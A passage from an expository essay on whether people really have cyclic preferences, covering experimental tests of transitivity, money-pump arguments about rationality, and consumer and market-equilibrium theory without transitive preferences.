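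Their main model is a simplified version of Tversky's additive difference model. Number the five gambles in order, and let d be the number of steps between two of them, from 1 for neighbours to 4 for the two extremes. The person's strength of preference for the gamble with the higher payoff is

a₀ + a₁d

and the probability of choosing it rises with this number along the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. If a₀ is positive and a₁ is negative, the person may take the higher payoff when the gambles are close together and the better chance of winning when they are far apart. For Tversky's first participant, the best values are 2.52 and −0.98, so the preference switches between two and three steps. These two numbers predict that the participant will choose gamble a over b 82% of the time and a over e 20% of the time. The actual figures were 75% and 15%.

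A rival model replaces the sloping line with a single jump, as in a lexicographic semiorder. The table shows how many people had strong Bayesian support for either model with values that imply intransitive preferences.

| Data | People tested | Model violates weak stochastic transitivity | Model violates the triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky (screened) | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Montgomery (screened) | 5 | 4 | 4 |
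| Regenwetter and colleagues | 18 | 4 | 1 |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober | 29 | 11 | 8 |
| Kalenscher and colleagues | 30 | 16 | 11 |

In the three unscreened samples, 31 of 77 people (40%) fell into the first group and 20 (26%) into the second. Conventional significance tests gave lower figures, 31% and 14%. The sloping model did much better than the jump model, which suggests that most of these people were weighing differences in payoff against differences in chance. Tversky's explanation, that they ignored small differences, fits fewer of them.

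These counts are probably biased towards cycles. A model gets a higher Bayes factor if it makes narrow predictions that turn out to be right. The cyclic models have only two or three parameters, while weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture model put loose limits on ten choice probabilities. Ranyard and colleagues found that narrow transitive models usually beat the broad transitive ones too. Their narrow transitive models were all special cases of the cyclic ones, so they didn't test a theory such as expected utility with errors. The choice of models can change the count a great deal. In 2015, another team found that models allowing intransitivity best described only seven of the 30 people whom Tobias Kalenscher and colleagues had tested.

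The successful predictions are harder to dismiss. In four of the five studies, Ranyard and colleagues could use one set of a person's choices to predict whether she would violate weak stochastic transitivity in another. Of the 29 people they expected to violate it, 20 made choices that strongly supported a cyclic model, compared with 5 of the 31 they expected to be transitive. In one study, they predicted unhurried choices from choices made under time pressure. If the cycles were only careless mistakes, one set of choices should be little help in predicting the next. A stable habit of switching between preference orders could still produce such a result, but only for people whose choices satisfy the triangle inequality.

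The rate of cycling that a study finds also depends partly on how it displays the options. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports three experiments, one of them a preregistered replication, that used the kind of statistical test Regenwetter and colleagues recommend. Some people violated transitivity, but there were far fewer violations when the display made it easier to combine all the attributes of one option before looking at the other. Tversky expected the same of voters who hear candidates give separate speeches instead of debating.

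### What response times can reveal

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tried to get past the dispute over models of error by using how long people take to choose. People usually choose faster when they have a strong preference, and they make more mistakes when they are close to indifferent. Mistakes should therefore tend to be slow. The method works as follows:

1. Offer a person each pair many times, and record what she chooses and how long she takes.
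2. For every time t, work out the share of all presentations in which she had chosen x within t seconds, and the same for y.
3. If the share for x is never below the share for y, and is above it at some point, conclude that she prefers x. If each is ahead at different times, conclude nothing.
4. If the preferences revealed in this way form a cycle, count it as a revealed violation of transitivity.

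The proof is short. Suppose that each time she sees the pair, she feels some momentary strength of preference s, which is positive if it favours x and negative if it favours y. Her true preference is the average of s, which the researchers call v(x,y). She chooses x when s is positive, and she chooses faster the further s is from zero. Choosing x within t seconds then means that s was at least some number k, and choosing y within t seconds means that s was at most −k. The test in step 3 therefore checks that P(s ≥ k) ≥ P(s ≤ −k) for every k above zero. The average of s is the total of these differences:

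v(x,y) = ∫₀^∞ [P(s ≥ k) − P(s ≤ −k)] dk

If the difference is never negative, the average can't be negative either, whatever the distribution of s looks like.

The example of Jim's adviser shows how this method can tell a cycle from a change of mind. Suppose she scores the nearest meeting place 2, the next one 1 and the farthest 0. On two of the three days A leads B by one point, and on the third B leads A by two. She chooses A twice as often as B, but chooses B faster. B is ahead among her quickest decisions, so we don't conclude that she prefers A. The same happens with the other two pairs. In general, if a person always has some transitive scoring, her average leads around any cycle add up to zero, so they can't all be positive.

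The method assumes that errors average out to zero and that, within a pair, a stronger momentary preference always means a faster choice. The researchers describe their results as conclusive because they assume nothing else of substance about the errors. But the assumption about speed matters a great deal. If Jim's adviser took equally long over every decision, A would be ahead of B at every point in time because she chose it more often. The method would then attribute a cycle to her even though her preferences were transitive every day.

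The researchers applied it to two existing datasets. In Davis-Stober and colleagues' experiment, 60 people chose between lotteries in 20 pairs, 48 times per pair. In Kalenscher's, 30 people chose from ten pairs, 20 times per pair, while in a brain scanner.

| | Davis-Stober and colleagues | Kalenscher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 30 |
| Preferences revealed, as a share of choices | 57% | 77% |
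| Possible cycles in which every preference was revealed | 21% | 54% |
| Share of those that violated transitivity | 19.2% | 13.8% |
| Range across individuals | 2% to 40% | 0% to 50% |

The figures of 19.2% and 13.8% are shares of possible cycles, averaged over people, not shares of people. They leave out possible cycles in which the method could not reveal all the preferences. Revealed violations make up roughly 4% of all possible cycles in the larger study and 6% to 8% in the smaller one. In the most common violations, which resembled Tversky's, people accepted a series of small trade-offs between payoff and probability but rejected the large trade-off that these added up to.

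Some of the cycles that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues count could be due to chance, so their figures may not be the lower bound on cyclic preferences that they take them to be. The figures would be a lower bound if they knew the true distribution of each person's choices and response times, but they had to estimate it from a limited number of answers. Their main analysis counts a preference as revealed whenever one estimated curve stays above the other, with no allowance for chance. Suppose someone tossed a coin for each of 20 choices between x and y, and her response times were unrelated to the results. If we counted her choices in order of speed, the count for x would never fall below the count for y in 17.6% of cases, and the count for y would never fall below the count for x in another 17.6%. Before any smoothing of the curves, the method would therefore reveal a preference in about 35%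 of pairs even though she had none, and a quarter of the triples with all three preferences revealed would be cyclic.

One of the researchers' own examples is Participant 27 in Kalenscher's study, who chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 13 of 20 choices, the 38% chance of $425 over a 35% chance of $450 in 18 of 20, and the 35% chance of $450 over the 41% chance of $400 in 12 of 20. The response times supported all three preferences, so the method counts this as a genuine cycle. But someone choosing at random between the last two gambles would pick the 35% chance of $450 at least 12 times out of 20 about a quarter of the time.

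The method finds many more preferences in both datasets than it would if people chose by coin toss, so it is clearly detecting something. There is also some evidence that the violations aren't just slow mistakes. In Kalenscher's data, 90% of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity involved only pairs on which the person was faster than usual, compared with 54% in the larger study. Some of the cycles are therefore probably real, but the method does not establish a minimum rate.

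### Choices that nobody designed to cycle

Most of these experiments used options that researchers had built or selected to produce cycles. Cycles seem rarer in other choices. In public-budget polls from 2025, 69 of 76 people were fully transitive within each group of options. The other seven (9%) include anyone whose cycle came from a mistake, so the share with truly cyclic preferences was probably smaller. However, the groups were small, and transitivity is easier to satisfy with fewer options.

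With more options, perfect transitivity becomes rare even among people whose answers are close to a ranking, as in Osborne and Rubinstein's holiday survey. Respondents answered each question once, so we cannot tell from the survey whether cycles reflect their preferences or mistakes.

The results also vary with what people are choosing between. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite studies that found frequent violations in choices between sums of money paid at different dates, and between products such as sound systems, flight plans and software packages. They describe the evidence as less robust for hypothetical medical treatments and for potential sexual partners.

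### Preference reversals

One of the best-known findings about risky choice long seemed to show that cyclic preferences were common. People often choose a bet with a high chance of a modest prize over a bet with a lower chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second. Suppose someone chooses a 90% chance of $50 over a 50% chance of $100, but values the first at $35 and the second at $40. If the prices are accurate, her preferences form a cycle. She likes the 90% bet better than the 50% bet, the 50% bet as much as $40, $40 better than $35, and $35 as much as the 90% bet.

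Loomes, Starmer and Sugden suggested in 1989 that cyclic preferences might explain these reversals. But people may also judge bets differently when they set a price than when they choose, or they may make mistakes in either task. Replacing the prices with choices helps separate these explanations. If her preferences really are cyclic, she should choose the 50% bet over $37, $37 over the 90% bet, and the 90% bet over the 50% bet.

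Birnbaum and Schmidt's experiment offered these choices. The cycle that would explain a preference reversal runs opposite to the one they were looking for, and it was just as rare. Across their three series, no more than three people in any group of 127 to 160 made choices that formed this cycle both times. Everyone was offered the same sure sums, which may not have fallen between each person's two prices, so the test could have missed some cycles. Butler and Pogrebna found a similar result with their control triple, which they modelled on standard reversal bets.

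Their fourth triple is an exception, because its most common cycle is the one that a preference reversal implies, in which people prefer the sure sum to the safer bet, the riskier bet to the sure sum, and the safer bet to the riskier one. So cyclic preferences can contribute to reversals, and may contribute a good deal for some lotteries. For standard bets, the direct choices suggest that cyclic preferences contribute very little to reversals.

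*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, the study of 323 experiments described in the last section, suggests that noise explains much of the rest. If so, most reversals don't require cyclic preferences, or even different standards for choosing and pricing. These results don't show exactly how much each of the three causes contributes, but they do mean that a high rate of preference reversals is poor evidence for a high rate of cyclic preferences.

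### How common, and under what conditions

Probably between almost none and about 5% of people have a stable cyclic preference among three options that weren't designed to produce a cycle. The evidence comes mainly from small bets, and from experiments in which people who cycled once rarely did so again. For gambles like Tversky's, estimates run from about 5%, if we count only people who significantly violate the triangle inequality, to 40%, if we count everyone whom a cyclic model describes best. Between 15% and 25% seems most plausible, because that matches the share of people whose choices are hard to explain with transitive preferences even if they can change their minds.

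The higher figures show that researchers can produce cycles in a sizeable minority of people when they know which differences people tend to overlook or exaggerate. None of these experiments measured how often people in everyday life face a series of options in which each step looks worthwhile but the whole series does not, so the figures don't show that cycles are common in everyday choices.

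## Are cyclic preferences irrational?

If some people really have cyclic preferences, either they are making a mistake or rationality does not require transitivity. The best-known argument that they are making a mistake is the money pump, in which a person with cyclic preferences would accept a series of trades one by one and end up with the option she started with and less money.

### Three trades with a department head

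Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, tell the story of Mr S., whose department head can offer him three jobs:

- full professor, with a salary of $5,000
- associate professor, with a salary of $5,500
- assistant professor, with a salary of $6,000

Mr S. prefers the full professorship to the associate one because the higher rank is worth more to him than the $500 he would give up. He prefers the associate professorship to the assistant one for the same reason. But he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because $1,000 is too much to give up for rank.

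Suppose he starts as an assistant professor. The department head offers to make him an associate professor for $1, and he pays. He pays another dollar to become a full professor, and a third to become an assistant professor again. He now has the job he started with and is $3 poorer, and the department head can begin again. (In the original the bribes are $25, and the story breaks off as the department head proposes the third trade.)

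Davidson and colleagues also give an argument that involves no trades. They define a choice as rational if the person prefers no other available option to it, so Mr S. has no rational choice when he can pick any of the three jobs.

In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Rabinowicz replies that a preference between two options settles what to choose only when those two are the whole menu. Someone with a symmetrical cycle, like Condorcet's, might reasonably consider all three options equally worth choosing when all three are available. Rabinowicz calls such a cycle benign, and calls a cycle vicious if no option on the full menu is worth choosing. The money pump is the stronger argument because it uses only choices between two options, so it works against both kinds of cycle.

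### What the argument assumes

The pump relies on several premises:

- If Mr S. prefers one job to another, he would pay some amount, however small, to get it.
- His preferences stay the same throughout.
- At each offer he considers only what he can still get, and ignores offers that have passed.
- The job he ends up with is the same as the one he started with, apart from the money.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
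- If preferences force a person to act irrationally in one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, even if nobody ever tries to exploit them.

The simple version also assumes that Mr S. considers only the current trade. The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that a person who foresees the later trades can stop the pump. If the department head knows the plan and Mr S. doesn't, Mr S.'s loss may show only that he was badly informed.

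Suppose he knows the plan and reasons backwards from the last trade. As a full professor, he would pay to become an assistant professor, so accepting the second trade would leave him an assistant professor again and $3 poorer. He would rather remain an associate professor, so he would refuse the second trade. Knowing this, he accepts the first trade and stops, having paid only a dollar for a job he prefers to his first one. People often suppose, wrongly, that he would refuse to trade at all.

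### Pumps that work on people who look ahead

Rabinowicz found that a persistent exploiter can still pump Mr S. Suppose the department head will make three offers whatever happens, and repeats any offer that Mr S. refuses. Mr S. will accept the last offer, because nothing follows it. He will also accept the second, by the same backward reasoning. If he accepts the first offer too, he will make three trades and end up as an assistant professor, $3 poorer. If he refuses it, he will make only two and end up as a full professor, $2 poorer. He prefers the first result, so he knowingly makes all three trades.

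This version is weak because Mr S. can predict what would happen after a refusal only by assuming that he would go on choosing rationally even after an irrational choice. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) avoids this problem with a different series of offers, which ends as soon as he accepts one. In this series, Mr S. starts as a full professor.

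1. He can pay $1 to remain a full professor.
2. If he refuses, he can become an associate professor for free.
3. If he refuses again, he can become an assistant professor for free.

He could keep his job without paying by refusing all three offers. But he would accept the third, because he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one. At the second offer he would therefore be choosing between the associate and assistant professorships, and he would take the associate one. So at the first offer he is choosing between paying $1 to remain a full professor and becoming an associate professor. He pays, in effect to protect himself from his later choices.

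Here he only needs to trust that he will stay rational as long as his earlier choices were rational. Suppose it would be rational to refuse the first two offers. He would then still be rational at the third offer and would accept it, which would leave him an assistant professor. But he prefers the associate professorship he would get from the second offer, so refusing that offer would be a mistake. If refusing the first offer were rational, he would therefore accept the second. But he would rather pay a dollar and remain a full professor, so refusing the first offer would be a mistake too.

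The same method works for cycles of any length. He can also lose any amount of money this way if he would always pay one more cent to move to a job he prefers, however much he had already paid. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a longer series of offers in which such a person would pay more than $1,000,000 at the first offer to keep what he already has.

### The premises still in dispute

Someone who can commit himself to a plan escapes even these pumps. In 1990 the philosopher Edward McClennen argued for "resolute choice", which means picking a plan with an acceptable result and sticking to it. A resolute Mr S. would plan to refuse all three of Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's offers. He would have to turn down the assistant professorship at the last one, although he prefers it to his current job. McClennen explained such refusals by saying that adopting a plan changes how a person evaluates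 the options when the time comes. If so, a resolute person escapes by giving up one of the preferences in the cycle while the trades last. Resolute choice therefore gives people with cyclic preferences a practical defence, but it doesn't show that they can safely act on all of those preferences.

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson rejects resolute choice as an escape. Rabinowicz considers it a useful ability but not a requirement of rationality. He also denies that being exploitable proves a person irrational. We can judge preferences by the reasons for them as well as by their results, and a person may have good reasons for each preference in a cycle.

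He compares a person at different times to a couple who share their property. Suppose the wife prefers a red car to a blue one and a blue one to a green one, while the husband prefers green to red. A dealer can charge the wife to swap blue for red, the husband to swap red for green, and the wife again to swap green for blue. The couple lose money although neither has cyclic preferences. But they lose it because they disagree, whereas Mr S. wants the same things at every trade. The comparison is therefore a better defence of people whose preferences change than of Mr S.

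A defender of cycles can also deny that Mr S. gets the same job back, since "a full professorship that I paid for when I could have kept it for free" may be a different and worse option. Gustafsson replies that if we may divide up options however we like, no series of choices could count as irrational. He would separate two outcomes only if it can be rational to care about the difference. For example, someone may prefer staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to stay at home when the alternative is mountaineering. If staying at home as a coward is a separate outcome, there is no cycle. This restriction seems fair, and it removes some apparent cycles but not Mr S.'s.

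The forum post *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* disputes the premise about small payments. An exploiter can lower the price by asking for a small chance of a dollar, but there may be no physical way to produce a chance as small as he needs. This objection matters only for extremely weak preferences. Mr S. cares about differences of hundreds of dollars, so a price of one dollar is low enough.

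The premise about merely possible situations is more important in practice. Gustafsson acknowledges that his argument does not show that cyclic preferences are likely to do harm. Anyone who thinks preferences are irrational only if they tend to have bad results would need evidence about how often people with cyclic preferences lose money.

### What happens when experimenters pump people

Experimenters have mostly run money pumps on people who show preference reversals, choosing a safer bet but putting a higher price on a riskier one. In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, a male student had three times chosen a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600, with small losses otherwise. He valued the safer bet at 400 points and the riskier one at 550, although both pay about 385 points on average. Sarah Lichtenstein sold him the riskier bet for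 550, swapped it for the safer one and bought that back for 401, which left him 149 points down. He saw the problem at once but still preferred the safer bet, and he felt that a price below 400 for the riskier one would be wrong.

The best-known experiment is by Chu and Chu (1990), *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*. Participants whose choices and prices were inconsistent had to make cycles of trades that lost them money, known as money pumps. According to Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, the participants quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and they applied the lesson to new bets. Later experiments by Todd Cherry, Jason Shogren and a colleague found that the lesson carried over to hypothetical lotteries with prizes such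 as seeing a grizzly bear. People also learned from hypothetical money pumps, which lost them no real money.

Playing for real money alone doesn't produce this effect. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) describes a 1979 experiment in which David Grether and Charles Plott paid one group a fixed sum and let another play or sell its bets for real money. People who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one 56% of the time in the fixed-sum group and 70% in the real-money group. So people seem to change their answers because they have been pumped, and not just because money is at stake.

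However, we can learn little about cyclic preferences from these experiments, because reversals are poor evidence of them. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, conclude that reversals occur mainly because people put too high a price on bets with a small chance of a large prize. In one of the later experiments, pumping mainly lowered those prices, so people may have learned to price bets better without changing any preference between them. And a person who changes her answers after losing money may only want to stop losing it, which is a good reason whether or not her preferences were irrational.

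It is also unclear whether people learn the same lesson in ordinary markets. Loomes and colleagues point out that people rarely meet an obvious money pump outside a confidence trick. In their own experiment, which had repeated markets but no pump, preference reversals did not decline. But in field experiments with more than 800 people, reported in *The Market*, List and Millimet found that market experience made preferences more consistent. In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum calculate that an exploiter would have earned little from most of the inconsistencies in a set of household food purchases, so the sums at stake may often be low.

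### Can there be good reasons for a cycle?

The economist Paul Anand argued in 1993 that the usual defences of transitivity fail. Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, sets out two of his replies. Some philosophers say that a cycle is a logical mistake, like a contradiction. Anand answers that there is a contradiction only if we assume that adding or removing options cannot change a person's preferences. Davidson compared "preferred to" with "longer than", which we could hardly understand if it weren't transitive. Anand instead compares preference with sports results, where a low-ranked team may have the right players to beat the champions. Veit also lists 1991 work by the mathematician Peter Fishburn among the important criticisms of the standard theory.

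The sports example shows that the meaning of a word like "beats" doesn't make it transitive. But preferences have to guide choices, while match results don't. When a league needs a single winner, it usually adds up points, which gives each team one number, as a utility function does for each option.

In *Theory Choice and the Intransitivity of 'Is a Better Theory Than'*, Baumann (2005) argues that cycles can be reasonable when people judge by several independent criteria and at least one of them is non-linear, so that a large difference counts for more than the small differences that make it up. Suppose scientists compare three theories. The first explains much more than the second and is only slightly more complicated, and the second compares with the third in the same way. The scientists may reasonably prefer the first to the second and the second to the third. But the third may be so much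 simpler than the first that they prefer it. Mr S.'s preferences have the same structure, because $500 doesn't outweigh one rank but $1,000 outweighs two.

One could try to remove the cycle by scoring each theory's overall quality. Baumann objects that this assumes a single quality behind all the criteria. He argues more broadly in *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (2022) that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases and that choice is essentially comparative.

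The other side can reply that the large difference in simplicity consists of the two small ones, so if it matters so much, the scientists were wrong to give the small ones so little weight. Davidson and colleagues reason similarly about indifference, arguing that if the first item in a series is better than the last, at least two neighbours must differ in value. The disagreement is about whether value belongs to each option, in which case the small differences must add up to the large one, or only to comparisons between options, in which case they don't have to.

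### The self-torturer

In 1990 the philosopher Warren Quinn published the most famous example of an apparently reasonable preference cycle. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never move down. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each step seems worth taking. But at the highest settings he is in so much pain that he would gladly return all the money to go back to 0.

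Rabinowicz discusses a more everyday case with the same structure. People save time by walking across a beautiful lawn. One more crossing never visibly damages it, but many crossings ruin it. Someone may therefore prefer each extra crossing to stopping, but prefer no crossings to a thousand.

Neither case needs an exploiter. The self-torturer even gets paid for each step, but he ends up with something he considers worse than what he started with. Quinn thought that the self-torturer's preferences could be reasonable, and that he should choose a sensible stopping point in advance and keep to it, which is a form of resolute choice. If he plans to stop at setting 15, he will still prefer setting 16 when he reaches 15, so even Quinn's solution requires him to act against one of his preferences.

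A critic can say that some of the steps must be bad for the self-torturer even if he can't feel them. If he would give up more than $10 million to avoid the pain of setting 1,000, the harm of the thousand steps averages more than $10,000 each. He could also detect some differences indirectly, as the coffee drinker could by comparing two cups with a third. For example, settings 500 and 501 may feel alike even though only 501 feels worse than 480. But the averaging is valid only if the whole is as bad as the sum of its steps, which a defender of the self-torturer would deny.

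### A strict pump rules out only strict cycles

A money pump in which the person strictly prefers every trade requires a cycle of strict preferences, so acyclic preferences are enough to avoid it. The canteen customer, for example, prefers soup to salad and salad to pie, but is indifferent between soup and pie. If she starts with soup, no sequence of trades that she strictly prefers can bring her back to it.

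But an exploiter might pay her to complete the cycle, say by offering her one cent to swap her soup for pie. If any payment is enough to break her indifference, she accepts. He then charges her 50 cents to swap the pie for salad and another 50 cents to swap the salad for soup, so she ends up with soup again and 99 cents poorer. Her preferences over combinations of dishes and money are cyclic, even though those over dishes alone are not.

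The trick fails if a small payment wouldn't decide her choice, perhaps because she finds soup and pie hard to compare. Gustafsson uses "indifference" only for cases where any such payment would be decisive. Unless we assume that her case is like this, the pump supports only acyclicity rather than full transitivity.

### What this means for a model

If rationality requires transitivity, an investment adviser can defend using a transitive model even for clients whose preferences it does not describe, by saying that it shows what they should choose. This defence does not help someone who wants to predict what shoppers will buy, because shoppers may not choose as they should. It also fails if cyclic preferences can be reasonable, because the adviser might then be overriding a preference that her client has good reason to hold.

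The defence is strongest when people make a series of choices, each step costs something and they find it hard to stick to a plan, as in repeated trading. It is much weaker for a single choice between two options, where there is no series of trades to lose money on. Veit similarly argues that whether to assume transitivity depends on the purpose of the model, and that no single true theory of rationality can settle the matter in advance. The money pump also does not show which of his three preferences Mr S. should give up, so even an adviser who is sure that he should not have a cycle still has to find that out.

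## Can consumer and market theory do without transitivity?

To predict what shoppers will buy, economists need each shopper to have a best affordable choice. When preferences over separate options form a cycle, as when the canteen customer prefers soup to salad, salad to pie and pie to soup, none of those options is best. But most goods in a shop are divisible, so shoppers can also choose mixtures, and one of these may be best.

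Suppose the canteen lets her fill a plate with any mixture of the three dishes. She compares two plates by pairing every bite of one with every bite of the other, and prefers the plate that wins more of the pairings. Her preferences among single dishes still form a cycle, but a plate with a third of each dish ties with every other plate. Against a plate of soup, for example, its pie wins, its salad loses and its soup ties. She prefers no other plate to this one, so it is a best choice. (The same trick works for gambles, with probabilities in place of portions.)

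### Convexity in place of transitivity

The economist Hugo Sonnenschein proved in 1971 that this example is no fluke, a result that *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) restates. In a slightly more general form, the theorem is that a person has a best option if three conditions hold:

- The set of options is compact and convex. It is compact if it is bounded and includes its edges, and convex if every mixture of two options is also an option.
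- Her preferences are continuous. If she prefers y to x, she also prefers anything close enough to y to anything close enough to x.
- No option is a mixture of options that she prefers to it. In mathematical terms, x never lies in the convex hull of the set of options preferred to x.

The bundles of divisible goods that a shopper can afford meet the first condition if every price is positive. The third condition holds if her preferences are convex, meaning that if she prefers both y and z to x, she prefers every mixture of y and z to x.

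HET Website's *Incomplete and Intransitive Preferences* sets out a proof by Wayne Shafer and Sonnenschein. The proof gives each pair of options x and y a number, which is how far the pair would have to shift before the consumer stopped preferring y to x. This number is positive if she prefers y to x and zero if she doesn't. For each x, F(x) is the set of options y with the highest number. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees an option x* that is a mixture of options in F(x*). If she preferred anything to x*, the highest number for x* would be positive, so she would prefer everything in F(x*) to x*. But then x* would be a mixture of options she prefers to it, which the third condition rules out. So she prefers nothing to x*.

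Convexity restricts only what a consumer prefers to each option taken singly, whereas transitivity restricts how her preferences fit together across a chain of options. Her preferences can therefore form a cycle, as long as she can choose a mixture of the options that balances their competing attractions.

The theorem fails without convexity. For example, a walker on a circular path around a lake might always prefer to sit a little further clockwise than where she is. Her preferences are continuous and the path is compact, but she has no best place to sit, because the mixtures of places on the path that might have satisfied her are in the lake, where she can't sit. The theorem also fails without continuity. HET Website gives the example of someone who chooses a number from 0 to 1 and prefers larger numbers, except that he prefers 0 to 1. He has no best choice, because any number below 1 is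 worse than some larger number, and 1 is worse than 0.

The theorem therefore helps with divisible goods such as groceries, but not with Mr S.'s choice, because a full professorship cannot be divided. Even for divisible goods, convexity is a substantial assumption. Someone may prefer milk to water and orange juice to water, but not prefer a mixture of milk and orange juice to water.

### Shafer's consumer

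Shafer (1974), in *The Nontransitive Consumer*, showed how to calculate what such a person buys. He replaced the utility function with a continuous strength-of-preference function v(x,y), which is positive when she prefers x to y. Youmbi (2024), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences*, gives Shafer's example for bundles of three goods, which we can call bread, cheese and wine:

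v(x,y) = √(x₂/y₁) − √(y₂/x₁) + ln x₃ − ln y₃

Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the amounts of bread, cheese and wine in bundle x, and ln is the natural logarithm. More of any good always makes a bundle better, but the preferences cycle. The consumer prefers (4, 1, 5) to (1, 4, 4) by 0.22, (1, 4, 4) to (1, 1, 10) by 0.08, and (1, 1, 10) to (4, 1, 5) by 0.19.

Suppose the consumer demands x*, her best affordable bundle. Then v(y,x*) is at most zero for every bundle y she can afford, and exactly zero when y is x*. So y = x* maximises v(y,x*) over the bundles she can afford. This is an ordinary maximisation under a budget, except that the function being maximised depends on the solution, x*. At y = x*, the increase in v from adding a little of each good to y must be proportional to that good's price.

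For Shafer's function, these conditions imply that she spends the same amount on bread as on cheese, and √(p₂/p₁) times as much on wine as on the other two together, where p₁ and p₂ are the prices of bread and cheese. If every good costs $1 and she has $8, she buys 2 units of bread, 2 of cheese and 4 of wine. Despite the cycle, she has exactly one best bundle at any positive prices.

### Markets without ranked preferences

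A market is in equilibrium if everyone buys a best affordable bundle at the going prices and supply covers demand for every good. The classic proofs from the 1950s that such prices exist assumed transitive preferences. Mas-Colell's *An equilibrium existence theorem without complete or transitive preferences* (1974) removed the assumption, building on Sonnenschein's work. Gale and Mas-Colell's *An equilibrium existence theorem for a general model without ordered preferences* (1975) gave another proof, and they published corrections to it in 1979. Also in 1975, Shafer and Sonnenschein extended the result to economies in which one person's choices affect what others want and can do.

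One way to prove it is to add an imaginary trader who sets the prices and prefers prices that give the total shortage of goods a higher value. A fixed-point argument like the one for a single shopper then applies to the shoppers and the price-setter together. At the fixed point, no shopper can afford anything she prefers to what she has chosen, and the price-setter can't increase the value of the shortage. That value can't be positive, because shoppers can't spend more than they have. If any good ran short, the price-setter could make the value positive by raising that good's price alone, so no good runs short.

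McKenzie (1981), in *The Classical Theorem on Existence of Competitive Equilibrium*, dropped the assumption of transitivity from the standard theorem. *Equilibrium Theory with Unbounded Consumption Sets* (2008) also does without the assumption, and extends the theory to asset markets where traders can sell short without limit. The need to prove that an equilibrium exists is therefore a poor reason to insist on transitive preferences, at least where goods are divisible and preferences are convex.

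Equilibrium also keeps its best-known virtue. No reallocation of the existing goods is one that everyone strictly prefers, and the usual proof never uses transitivity:

1. Suppose there were a reallocation that everyone strictly preferred to the equilibrium.
2. Each person's new bundle must cost more than her income. Otherwise she could have afforded something she preferred to the bundle she bought.
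3. So the new bundles together cost more than everyone's income, which is the value of all the goods in the economy.
4. But the reallocation only hands out those same goods, so it can't cost more than they are worth.

Preferences enter only at step 2, where each person compares just two bundles.

In a stronger version, nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, and the usual proof does use transitivity. Suppose a consumer finds a bundle y exactly as good as the bundle x she bought, and y costs less than her income. She could afford y plus a little extra, which she prefers to y. By transitivity, she also prefers this larger bundle to x, so x was not her best choice. The same conclusion holds for Shafer's consumer without transitivity, because v(y,x) rises when y grows.

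Still, efficiency means less when preferences cycle. If everyone had the same cycle over three ways of dividing the goods, they could vote unanimously to move from the first to the second, then to the third, then back to the first. The theorem establishes only that no move away from an equilibrium would have unanimous support.

### Substitution effects and consumer surplus

Without a utility function, a modeller also loses the guarantee that substitution effects are symmetric. A substitution effect is the change in a shopper's purchases when a price rises and she gets just enough money to keep buying her old bundle. If she maximises a utility function, the substitution effect of the bread price on her cheese purchases equals that of the cheese price on her bread purchases. The two are equal because both are the same second derivative of the function that gives the least cost of reaching each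 level of utility at any prices.

Shafer's consumer breaks this rule. She starts with 2 units of bread, 2 of cheese and 4 of wine, all priced at $1 a unit. If the price of bread rises by one cent and she gets two cents in compensation, she buys about 0.01 units more cheese. If the price of cheese rises by one cent instead, with the same compensation, the amount of bread she buys doesn't change to two decimal places.

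Ten goods have 90 effects of one good's price on another's demand, and symmetry of substitution effects alone cuts the number to estimate to 45. But Quah (2000), in *Weak Axiomatic Demand Theory*, points out that total demand need not have this symmetry even if every shopper maximises a utility function. As in voting, a group can lack a property that all its members have. A weaker condition, which doesn't need transitivity, is that substitution effects are negative, so that a compensated price rise never makes people buy more of the good. Quah adds that tests on aggregate data give considerably less support to symmetry than to this weaker condition.

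The more serious loss is in judging whether a price change makes people better off. Economists often use consumer surplus, the area to the left of a demand curve between the old price and the new one. *Consumer Surplus when Preferences are Intransitive* (Fountain, 1981) showed that economists can still calculate it from compensated demand, which is what people would buy if they got money to make up for the price change. But the result is only a hypothetical compensation payment, and no longer measures the change in utility in money or exactly what a person would pay for the change.

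The three bundles in the consumer's cycle show why. Suppose a series of policies moves her from (4, 1, 5) to (1, 1, 10), then to (1, 4, 4), and then back to (4, 1, 5). After the first move, she could give up 1.76 units of wine before she stopped preferring her new bundle to her old one. She could give up 0.32 units after the second move and 1 unit after the third. An analyst who added these amounts would report a gain worth about 3.1 units of wine, although she has exactly what she started with. If she had a utility function, at least one of the moves would have to be a loss.

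Economists usually observe only ordinary demand and use it to approximate compensated demand. Fountain found that without transitivity, the usual mathematical link between the two generally does not hold, so economists must assume that an "inconsistency effect" of the price change is small.

### What purchases can reveal

Researchers can use revealed preference to test transitivity from purchase records alone. If a shopper buys one bundle when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the first. The weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP) forbids two different bundles from each being revealed preferred to the other. The strong axiom (SARP) adds transitivity by forbidding revealed-preference cycles of any length.

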